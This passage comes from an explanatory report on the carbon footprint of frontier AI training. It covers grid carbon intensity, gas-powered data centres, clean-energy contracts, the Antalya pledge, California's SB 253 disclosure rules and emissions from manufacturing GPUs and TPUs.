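The example run from earlier uses 1,000 megawatt-hours and emits 445 tonnes on an average grid or 22 tonnes in Montréal. If each year's run uses three times the energy of the last, the Montréal run three years later will emit 594 tonnes, more than the original run would on the average grid. On the average grid, that later run would emit about 12,000 tonnes. Moving to Montréal therefore cuts each year's emissions by 95% but doesn't slow their growth.

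Cleaner electricity is much more likely to offset the growth in compute if energy use grows more slowly. Power for frontier training has doubled each year, according to Ostrovsky, and energy use would grow at the same rate if runs stopped getting longer. If energy use instead grew by 25% a year, as the IEA projects for all AI-focused data centres until 2030, a 20-fold cut in the carbon intensity of electricity could take 13 years and still keep emissions level, which is enough time to build many power plants. If the cut came sooner, emissions would fall.

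Grids are not getting cleaner that fast on their own. The average carbon intensity of Google's grids has fallen by about 3% a year since 2019, which would offset only about 3% annual growth in energy use.

A developer doesn't have to wait for the average grid to get cleaner. If new zero-carbon plants met all of its additional demand, hour by hour, its emissions wouldn't rise, however fast its energy use grew. But when energy use triples in a year, two thirds of the new total comes from supply added that year, so a developer that started with clean electricity would run mostly on gas after a few years of building gas plants.

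### What powers the new data centres

Much of the new supply is gas. Ostrovsky estimates that data centres got roughly 60% of their energy from non-renewable sources in 2020 and 65% in 2026, compared with about 57% for the American grid. Non-renewable sources include nuclear power, which emits very little carbon, so these shares don't translate directly into emissions. But Ostrovsky attributes the increase to gas turbines, and says the non-renewable share may fall towards 2030 as more data centres connect to the grid.

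Companies choose gas mainly because it is quick. A grid connection can take years, whereas xAI used on-site gas turbines to help bring 140 megawatts online in 122 days at Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where it trained Grok 4. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

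On-site gas can also be worse for the climate than the grid it replaces. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, gives 414 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for American data centres and up to 727 for those with dedicated gas plants. The higher figure is per kilowatt-hour used by the computers, so it includes the energy for cooling. At that rate, Grok 4's training run would have emitted about 188,000 tonnes rather than the 154,000 given by Epoch AI. The institute expects data centres' carbon intensity to improve by 2030 in Europe and nearly everywhere else, but to worsen in the United States.

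A Harvard study published in November 2026 gives the most detailed recent estimate of emissions from existing American data centres. The researchers modelled 403 of the largest centres from May 2024 to April 2025 (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, Associated Press). These centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and emitted 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Denmark. This emissions estimate is two to three times what earlier studies had found. It covers all kinds of computing, and most of the AI building boom came after the period studied.

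Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, below the American average of 370. *Decarbonising data centres*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts American data centres at 548 grams, 48% above the average. At that rate, the same 82 terawatt-hours would have emitted 45 million tonnes. The Öko-Institut's figure of 414 grams is closer to the Harvard result, especially if it is also per kilowatt-hour of computing. Companies rarely publish how much electricity each site uses, so researchers have to model it, and nobody can yet say whether existing centres are cleaner or dirtier than the grid.

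The plans for new data centres look dirtier. In *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, the climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) finds that a selection of major American projects is arranging to get 70% of its power from fossil fuels, 15% from the grid and 15% from renewables. Among power projects waiting to connect to the American grid, the fossil-fuel share of potential generation rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% two years later. Joshi is a strong critic of the industry, the selection isn't a representative sample, and developers won't build everything in the queue. Still, the rising fossil share makes a quick fall in carbon intensity seem unlikely.

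One of Joshi's examples is Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of 1.7 gigawatts of fossil-fuelled generators in November 2026. He estimates that they would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. That implies that they would run at about 80% of capacity all year, assuming a typical carbon intensity for gas. They would emit far less if they served mostly as backup.

Some of this gas use may be avoidable. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when other demand peaks, the existing American grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity. Training runs could in principle pause for those hours, but the technical problems are considerable, and companies with billions of dollars in chips don't like to leave them idle.

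### Contracts for clean power

Technology companies are also among the largest buyers of clean electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. The reactor's owner, Constellation, planned to restart it. In 2025 Meta signed a 20-year contract with Constellation for the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, which was already running.

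Growth in demand quickly uses up the supply from even very large clean electricity contracts. If the 12 gigawatts that Google contracted for in 2025 were wind and solar farms averaging 30% of their maximum output, they would supply about 32 terawatt-hours a year. Google's consumption rose by 35% in 2025, to 43.6 terawatt-hours. If consumption kept growing at that rate, the new plants would cover less than two years of growth. Joshi finds that renewable purchase contracts of any kind covered only a fifth of European data centres' consumption in 2025.

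Amazon instead aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), a report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com. A company that met this target exactly would still emit more from electricity than in 2019 if its electricity use grew more than 2.9-fold over that period, or about 10% a year. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in its 2025 report, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, partly because the company is also electrifying its deliveries and buildings.

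#### How one total rises while the other falls

Google's published figures show how contracts can make emissions appear to fall. Between 2023 and 2025, its location-based emissions grew by 5.8 million tonnes. The amount that Google subtracts for its contracts and certificates grew by 6.4 million, from 5.9 to 12.3 million, so its market-based emissions fell by 0.6 million. (The fall disappears if one adds back the emissions that Google moved to another category in 2025.)

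Both totals can be correct under their own rules, but neither shows whether a contract led someone to build a clean power plant that wouldn't otherwise exist, which is what matters most for the climate.

#### Do contracts add clean supply?

Those who think so point to how power plants are financed. A wind farm costs a great deal before it sells any electricity, and banks lend more readily when a large company has promised to buy the output for 15 or 20 years. At Three Mile Island, Microsoft's promise to buy electricity gave the owner a reason to reopen a closed reactor. Technology companies can also pay more than most buyers. Wood Mackenzie estimates the cost of new nuclear power at $155 per megawatt-hour, gas with carbon capture at $135 to $145, and renewables with enough long-life batteries for a data centre at over $400. Even at $400, electricity for the example run would cost about 57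 cents per chip-hour, and Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with the hardware.

Critics reply that many purchases change only who gets the credit. If a company buys certificates from an old hydroelectric dam, the dam produces the same electricity as before, and other customers lose the right to call their supply clean. Meta's contract for the Clinton reactor is harder to judge, because it adds almost no new power, but the plant might have closed without another source of income once its state subsidies ended, as they were due to in 2027. Wood Mackenzie doubts that the largest companies will give up market share or profit to cut carbon while they are competing over AI, and it expects a new nuclear plant to take more than ten years.

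Contracts that pay for new plants on the same grid probably add clean supply, while certificates from plants that would have run anyway add little or none. A market-based emissions total can treat both alike. If a contract adds exactly as much clean power as a new data centre uses, fossil generation stays level instead of falling. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) concludes that the United States can expand renewables at a reasonable cost, but that meeting growing demand while also displacing coal and gas will take government policy.

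### The Antalya pledge

At COP31, the United Nations climate talks held in Antalya in November 2026, host country Türkiye and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. The pledge calls on signatories to power AI sustainably, for example by increasing the share of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy. It also covers efficient design, environmental reporting and help for developing countries. Governments can choose further commitments from an annex, such as gradually requiring clean power for AI or asking AI providers to disclose their energy use.

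In its launch statement, ITU (2026) describes these as "measurable actions", but the main text sets no numerical target for the share of clean energy and no deadline. It states that its objectives "create no new obligations". A rising clean share wouldn't guarantee lower emissions. If the share rose from 35% to 50% while electricity use tripled, data centres would use 2.3 times as much non-clean electricity.

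Few of the most important companies and countries have joined the pledge. bdnews24.com reported 90 endorsements at the launch, including nine countries and one large technology company, China's Alibaba. South Korea was the only one of the nine countries with a substantial AI industry, and the United States did not attend the talks. The pledge stays open until the next conference at the end of 2027, and signatories are supposed to review their progress every year until 2030. The pledge may be most useful for improving measurement, since the ITU published guidelines in 2026 for assessing AI's whole environmental footprint and wants signatories to use them.

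### What California's disclosure rules can check

California has gone further and made some reporting compulsory. A 2023 law known as SB 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It sorts emissions into three groups:

- **Scope 1:** emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its own gas turbines
- **Scope 2:** emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys
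- **Scope 3:** other emissions along its supply chain and from the use of its products

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026. About 2,500 companies have to file, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before then.

The day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on business groups' challenge to SB 253. As WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains, the judges let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead because it consists of facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. They found that the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violates the right to free speech because it makes companies report on the conduct of others. The ruling is preliminary, and a lower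 court must now decide whether the rest of the law can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, the court could strike down the whole law.

The court also rejected one argument relevant to clean-energy claims, that California needed the reports to prevent misleading environmental advertising. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found no evidence in the record that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead people. They accepted the state's other aims, informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies in which compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. At the recent growth rate of frontier training, a cut of that size would offset less than a month of growth.

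Scope 1 and 2 reports help check the emissions of a developer that owns its data centres. Emissions from turbines like those at Colossus fall under Scope 1, where clean-energy certificates can't offset them. A location-based Scope 2 figure would reflect the grid's emissions regardless of the company's energy contracts. But company totals don't separate AI from other computing, or training from use.

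The loss of Scope 3 matters more for developers that rent their computing capacity. Joshi reports that Anthropic leases capacity at the Memphis site from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX would report the emissions from the turbines there under Scope 1, while Anthropic's share would probably fall under its own Scope 3. A developer could therefore train a model on gas power, report very little under Scopes 1 and 2, and still comply with the part of the law that the court left in force.

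## How much carbon comes from making the hardware?

Making the hardware adds a few per cent to the emissions of a frontier training run on gas power, but it can account for half of the total when the electricity is very clean. Most of these emissions come from factories in Asia and occur before training starts, so a developer can't avoid them by choosing a cleaner grid for its data centre. They fall mostly under the developer's Scope 3, so the reports that California now requires leave them out.

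### Where the carbon arises

Chip factories use a lot of electricity, buy materials that took energy to produce, and release process gases, many of which warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, add these up for each square centimetre of silicon and divide by the yield, the share of the output that works:

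carbon per cm² = (electricity × carbon intensity at the factory + materials + gases) ÷ yield

More advanced manufacturing processes emit more per square centimetre. Jiang and Chen use 1.2 kilograms for the process that made the V100 and 1.9 kilograms for the one that made the H100.

Making the memory often emits more carbon than making the processor. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Jiang and Chen use a figure of 1.9 kilograms of emissions per gigabyte for the H100's memory, while Faiz and colleagues use 0.4 for ordinary server memory. The rest of the embodied carbon comes from circuit boards, heat sinks, power supplies, ordinary processors and storage, and from the building with its cooling and electrical equipment.

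### Charging a run for its hardware

Analysts charge a run for the part of the hardware's life that it takes up:

embodied carbon of a run = manufacturing carbon × (time used ÷ lifetime)

Making the H100's processor, which covers 8.14 square centimetres, produces about 15 kilograms of emissions by Jiang and Chen's factor. Its 80 gigabytes of memory add 152 kilograms, for a total of about 168. Jiang and Chen assume a lifetime of five years, or 43,800 hours, so the manufacturing emissions come to about 4 grams per chip-hour. For the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, they come to about 940 tonnes.

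Epoch AI estimated that run's operational carbon at about 154,000 tonnes on gas power, so making the chips accounts for 0.6% of the total. At 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to Montréal's carbon intensity, the same electricity would emit 6,200 tonnes and the chips' share would rise to 13%.

The 168-kilogram figure excludes most of the server. Nvidia puts the board that holds eight H100s at 1,312 kilograms, or 164 per GPU, according to the emissions database Climatiq. The rest of the server can be estimated from *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of five TPUs. It gives 260 kilograms per chip for the host computer of the TPU v6e, which also serves eight chips. Adding 6% for networking, as Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede do, brings the total to about 450 kilograms per GPU.

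Google's figures imply that buildings add about 8 grams per kilowatt-hour used by the servers, or roughly 2,000 tonnes for the run. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede's estimate of 1,829 tonnes to build a one-megawatt data centre would instead add about 2,700 tonnes, if spread over 20 years. Buildings outlast several generations of servers, so the amount they add doesn't change if the servers are replaced sooner.

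| What counts | Server lifetime | Embodied carbon (tonnes) | Share of total, gas power | Share of total, 20 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU processor and memory | 5 years | 940 | 0.6% | 13% |
| Whole server and network | 5 years | 2,500 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Server, network and building | 5 years | 4,500 | 2.8% | 42% |
| Server, network and building | 3 years | 6,200 | 3.9% | 50% |
| Server, network and building | 2 years | 8,300 | 5.1% | 57% |

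If the electricity comes from gas, manufacturing accounts for at most about a twentieth of total emissions, even with the widest accounting boundary and the shortest hardware lifetime. A developer using gas power would therefore cut far more carbon by switching to cleaner electricity than by keeping its chips longer. With very clean power, electricity and hardware matter about equally.

The formula also spreads the carbon over every hour of a chip's life, including idle ones. If a chip does useful work for only 70% of those hours, each working hour should account for 43% more carbon.

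### Why published shares differ so much

Estimates of hardware manufacturing's share of total emissions range from about a tenth to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in the electricity used, because cleaner electricity lowers the total and so makes the same manufacturing emissions a larger share of it.

| Study | Carbon intensity of electricity (g/kWh) | Embodied share of total |
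|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, final training run | 57 | 22% |
| Wu and colleagues, Meta | – | about 33% |
| Schneider and colleagues, TPU v6e, location-based | 366 | 11% |
| Schneider and colleagues, TPU v6e, market-based | 135 | 24% |
| Schneider and colleagues, TPU v6e, 90% carbon-free power | 31 | 58% |

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, attributed about 11 of the training run's 50 tonnes of emissions to manufacturing. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the chips used 433 megawatt-hours and that generating this electricity emitted 24.7 tonnes, so the electricity was very clean. For the manufacture of each GPU, Luccioni and colleagues used a placeholder of 150 kilograms. Schneider and colleagues point out that the original source of this figure called it arbitrary. At 400 watts per chip, 433 megawatt-hours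 is about 1.1 million GPU-hours, so the placeholder accounts for less than 4 of the 11 tonnes. Most of the rest came from the servers.

Faiz and colleagues report that Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2022) estimated embodied carbon at a Meta data centre to be about half of operational carbon, or a third of the total. Wu's team had no figures for a GPU server, so they extrapolated 1,808 kilograms from Apple's assessment of a desktop computer, the 2019 Mac Pro. Spread over three years, this is about 69 grams an hour. If that were half of operational carbon, the server's electricity would emit only 138 grams an hour, which corresponds to about 300 watts on the world's average grid. A busy GPU server draws far more. The estimated ratio therefore probably reflects other equipment, long idle periods or much cleaner power, and it is a poor guide to a large training run.

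Google's study has the best data, because Schneider and colleagues had access to the chips' designs and measured power use across the company's working TPUs. They count emissions from the host computer and a share of the building, but not from racks, networking or separate storage, and they assume a six-year life. They estimate that running the chip factories on 90% carbon-free power would cut manufacturing emissions by about 47%. Most of the remaining emissions would come from gases and materials, which clean electricity doesn't affect.

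Hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of Google's reported corporate emissions in 2023, compared with roughly 25% of a TPU's lifetime emissions under the same market-based accounting. The corporate total also covers phones and other products, but the shares differ mainly because the GHG Protocol requires companies to report all the carbon from making a server in the year they buy it, whereas a life-cycle study spreads it over the server's life.

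### What one GPU emits before anyone switches it on

Estimates for a single H100 appear to agree fairly well. Nvidia reports 164 kilograms, and Jiang and Chen's factors give 168. *Towards Green AI* (2024) gives about 200, and Morand, Névéol and Ligozat calculate 225 in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026). Nvidia's figure covers everything from raw materials to the finished board, and Nvidia says a third party verified it.

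The two lowest figures agree partly by luck. Nvidia attributes 68 kilograms to memory, 42 to the GPU itself and 53 to the remaining parts. Jiang and Chen's factors give more than twice as much for memory, much less for the GPU and nothing for the other parts. Morand and colleagues get 176 kilograms for memory, which by their own factors implies an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Using 80 gigabytes would lower their total to about 197 kilograms.

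Estimates for the older A100 show a similar pattern. A study for the French environment agency ADEME puts its manufacturing carbon at 126 kilograms, and Morand and colleagues' model gives 123. The BLOOM study's arbitrary figure of 150 was fairly close to both. *More than carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) covers the A100 from raw materials to disposal. According to Morand and colleagues, it found that most of the chip's lifetime emissions came from use, and that roughly 90% of the manufacturing carbon came from the GPU and 10% from the memory. Morand's own model gives nearly the opposite split. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the breakdowns, which is a problem for forecasting because memory is growing faster than any other part.

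### More carbon per chip, usually less per FLOP

The table compares successive chips. Its rows use different boundaries, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Source and boundary | Chips | Embodied carbon per chip (kg) | Change per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Chen's factors, processor and memory | V100 to A100 | 67 to 85 | −52% |
| Jiang and Chen's factors, processor and memory | A100 to H100 | 85 to 168 | −38% |
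| Jiang and Chen's factors, processor and memory | H100 to B100 | 168 to 408 | +22% |
| Nvidia, eight-GPU board | H100 to B200 | 164 to 284 | −24% |
| Schneider and colleagues, with host and building | TPU v4 to v5p | 693 to 1,101 | −27% |
| Schneider and colleagues, with host and building | TPU v5e to v6e | 402 to 692 | −63% |

The sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B100 and B200) improved on the H100. Under Jiang and Chen's factors, the B100's 192 gigabytes of memory account for 374 of its 408 kilograms of manufacturing emissions, enough to cancel the gain in speed. Nvidia's verified figures are probably more accurate, since its estimate for the H100's memory was less than half of Jiang and Chen's.

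A 24% cut in embodied carbon per FLOP over about two years is small compared with the growth in compute. If a developer's largest training run uses five times as much compute each year, its embodied carbon still rises more than fourfold annually.

Morand and colleagues estimated the manufacturing emissions of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released from 2013 onwards and found that they rose from around 50 to around 200 kilograms per card. Part of the increase may come from their method, which assumes that a gigabyte of memory always takes the same area of silicon, although manufacturers have fitted more memory into each square centimetre over time. Morand and colleagues still think their model underestimates emissions from recent cards overall, because it also ignores the extra carbon from making finer circuits.

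Embodied carbon per FLOP is easy to misuse when estimating the footprint of a particular run. NVIDIA gives 0.66 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOP for the H100, whereas Schneider and colleagues give 58 grams for the TPU v5p. Applied to Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, these figures give 330 tonnes and 29,000 tonnes. The H100 figure implies that the chip runs for about four years at top speed in a mode that skips zeros, which doubles its rated speed but is of little use in ordinary training. The TPU figure includes the host and building, and it reflects chips that averaged about 22% of their peak speed across all kinds of work. Calculating from chip-hours avoids both problems.

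### When replacing old chips saves carbon

A developer can save electricity by replacing its chips early, but this means more manufacturing. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) refers to research on the break-even point, where the carbon saved by using less electricity equals the carbon emitted in making the new chips. Google's data allow a rough calculation of this point.

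One TPU v6e does the work of about 4.6 TPU v5e chips, and running it instead of them on Google's average grid in 2023 emits about 119 kilograms less per month. Making the v6e and its share of the host emits 583 kilograms, so the replacement offsets its manufacturing emissions in about five months. Replacing the v4 with the v5p would take nearly three years to do the same, because the v5p improved much less on the v4 than the v6e did on the v5e.

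On a cleaner grid, a new chip takes longer to offset the carbon emitted in making it. At 31 grams per kilowatt-hour, even the v6e would need nearly five years, most of its assumed life. Replacing hardware sooner can therefore lower total carbon on a dirty grid but raise it on a clean one.

These calculations assume that the developer switches off the old chips. Verheyden and Eeckhout point out in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure* that companies often keep old chips running beside the new ones, in which case the new chips add to emissions instead of reducing them. They calculated that even with a constant workload, adding each new TPU generation to the older ones would raise monthly emissions by 44% between the v4i and the v6e. When the workload grew 677-fold, matching the growth in frontier training compute, emissions rose 359-fold. A whole company's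 workload needn't grow that fast, so the 359-fold increase is better read as a warning about large runs than as an estimate of Google's emissions.

### Emissions from the whole build-out

Spreading manufacturing carbon over a chip's life makes sense for a single run, but it understates what the industry emits while it is expanding. Factories emit the carbon before the chips arrive. If purchases grow at a continuous rate g and hardware lasts L years, then

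carbon from this year's purchases ÷ carbon charged to this year's use = gL ÷ (1 − e^(−gL))

With a five-year life, the ratio is 1.7 when purchases grow 25% a year and 5.5 when they triple each year. This helps explain why Google's reported emissions from capital goods nearly doubled in two years.

Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 a quarter in early 2022 to more than a million at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI data that Morand and colleagues used. They estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1,074,000), about four and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity emissions from training Grok 4. Their figure excludes the servers and buildings.

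*Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) projects embodied and operational emissions together, using growth scenarios from the IEA and McKinsey. The model assumes that servers are replaced every three years and lets their embodied carbon change over time. *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, also by Vanderbauwhede, reports that in the IEA scenarios, electricity use reaches 750 to 1,750 terawatt-hours in 2035 and emissions reach 350 million to 1,250 million tonnes. In the worst case, embodied carbon is of the same order of magnitude as operational carbon.

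Vanderbauwhede notes that the world's electricity is getting cleaner by about 2.5% a year. At that rate, starting from today's world average, operational emissions in 2035 would be roughly 260 million tonnes in the lowest scenario and 600 million in the highest. Manufacturing and construction would then account for the other 90 million to 650 million.

The IEA scenarios' growth in electricity use looks moderate compared with 2025, when consumption grew 17% to 485 terawatt-hours, according to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers* (2026). From there, the highest scenario requires 14% growth a year and the lowest only 4%. The IEA now expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), so the lowest scenario, with 750 in 2035, already looks out of date.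 But if the 70% increase in emissions also starts from 2025, the IEA expects data centres' electricity to get cleaner by almost 4% a year, faster than Vanderbauwhede's 2.5%.

The upper estimate for manufacturing is harder to justify. Google's TPU v5p and v6e, with their hosts, took 1.6 to 2.1 tonnes of manufacturing carbon per kilowatt of average power. At those rates, replacing a third of all servers in the highest scenario would emit 110 million to 140 million tonnes a year. New capacity and buildings would add tens of millions more. To reach 650 million, embodied carbon per kilowatt would have to rise three- or fourfold by 2035. Morand and colleagues' cards followed roughly that trend over 12 years, but Google's data show no such rise. Manufacturing carbon per kilowatt went up by about 6% from the TPU v4i to the v5e, then fell by 9% from the v5e to the v6e, and it fell by 18% from the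 v4 to the v5p. (Ordinary servers may differ from both.)

Vanderbauwhede's most alarming result, that AI data centres could use up the entire global carbon budget by 2040, depends on rapid growth continuing for much longer. If data-centre electricity use kept growing 17% a year, it would reach about 5,100 terawatt-hours in 2040, roughly a sixth of all the electricity the world uses now. The IEA already expects shortages of chips and grid connections, which make that growth doubtful but not impossible.

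The lifetime of servers is uncertain too. Vanderbauwhede calls three years conservative because companies replace GPU servers within 18 months to two years, whereas Google's study assumes six years. A lifetime of six years instead of three would halve the emissions from replacing servers, but it would do little to reduce those from expansion, since a growing company has to buy more servers however long the old ones last.
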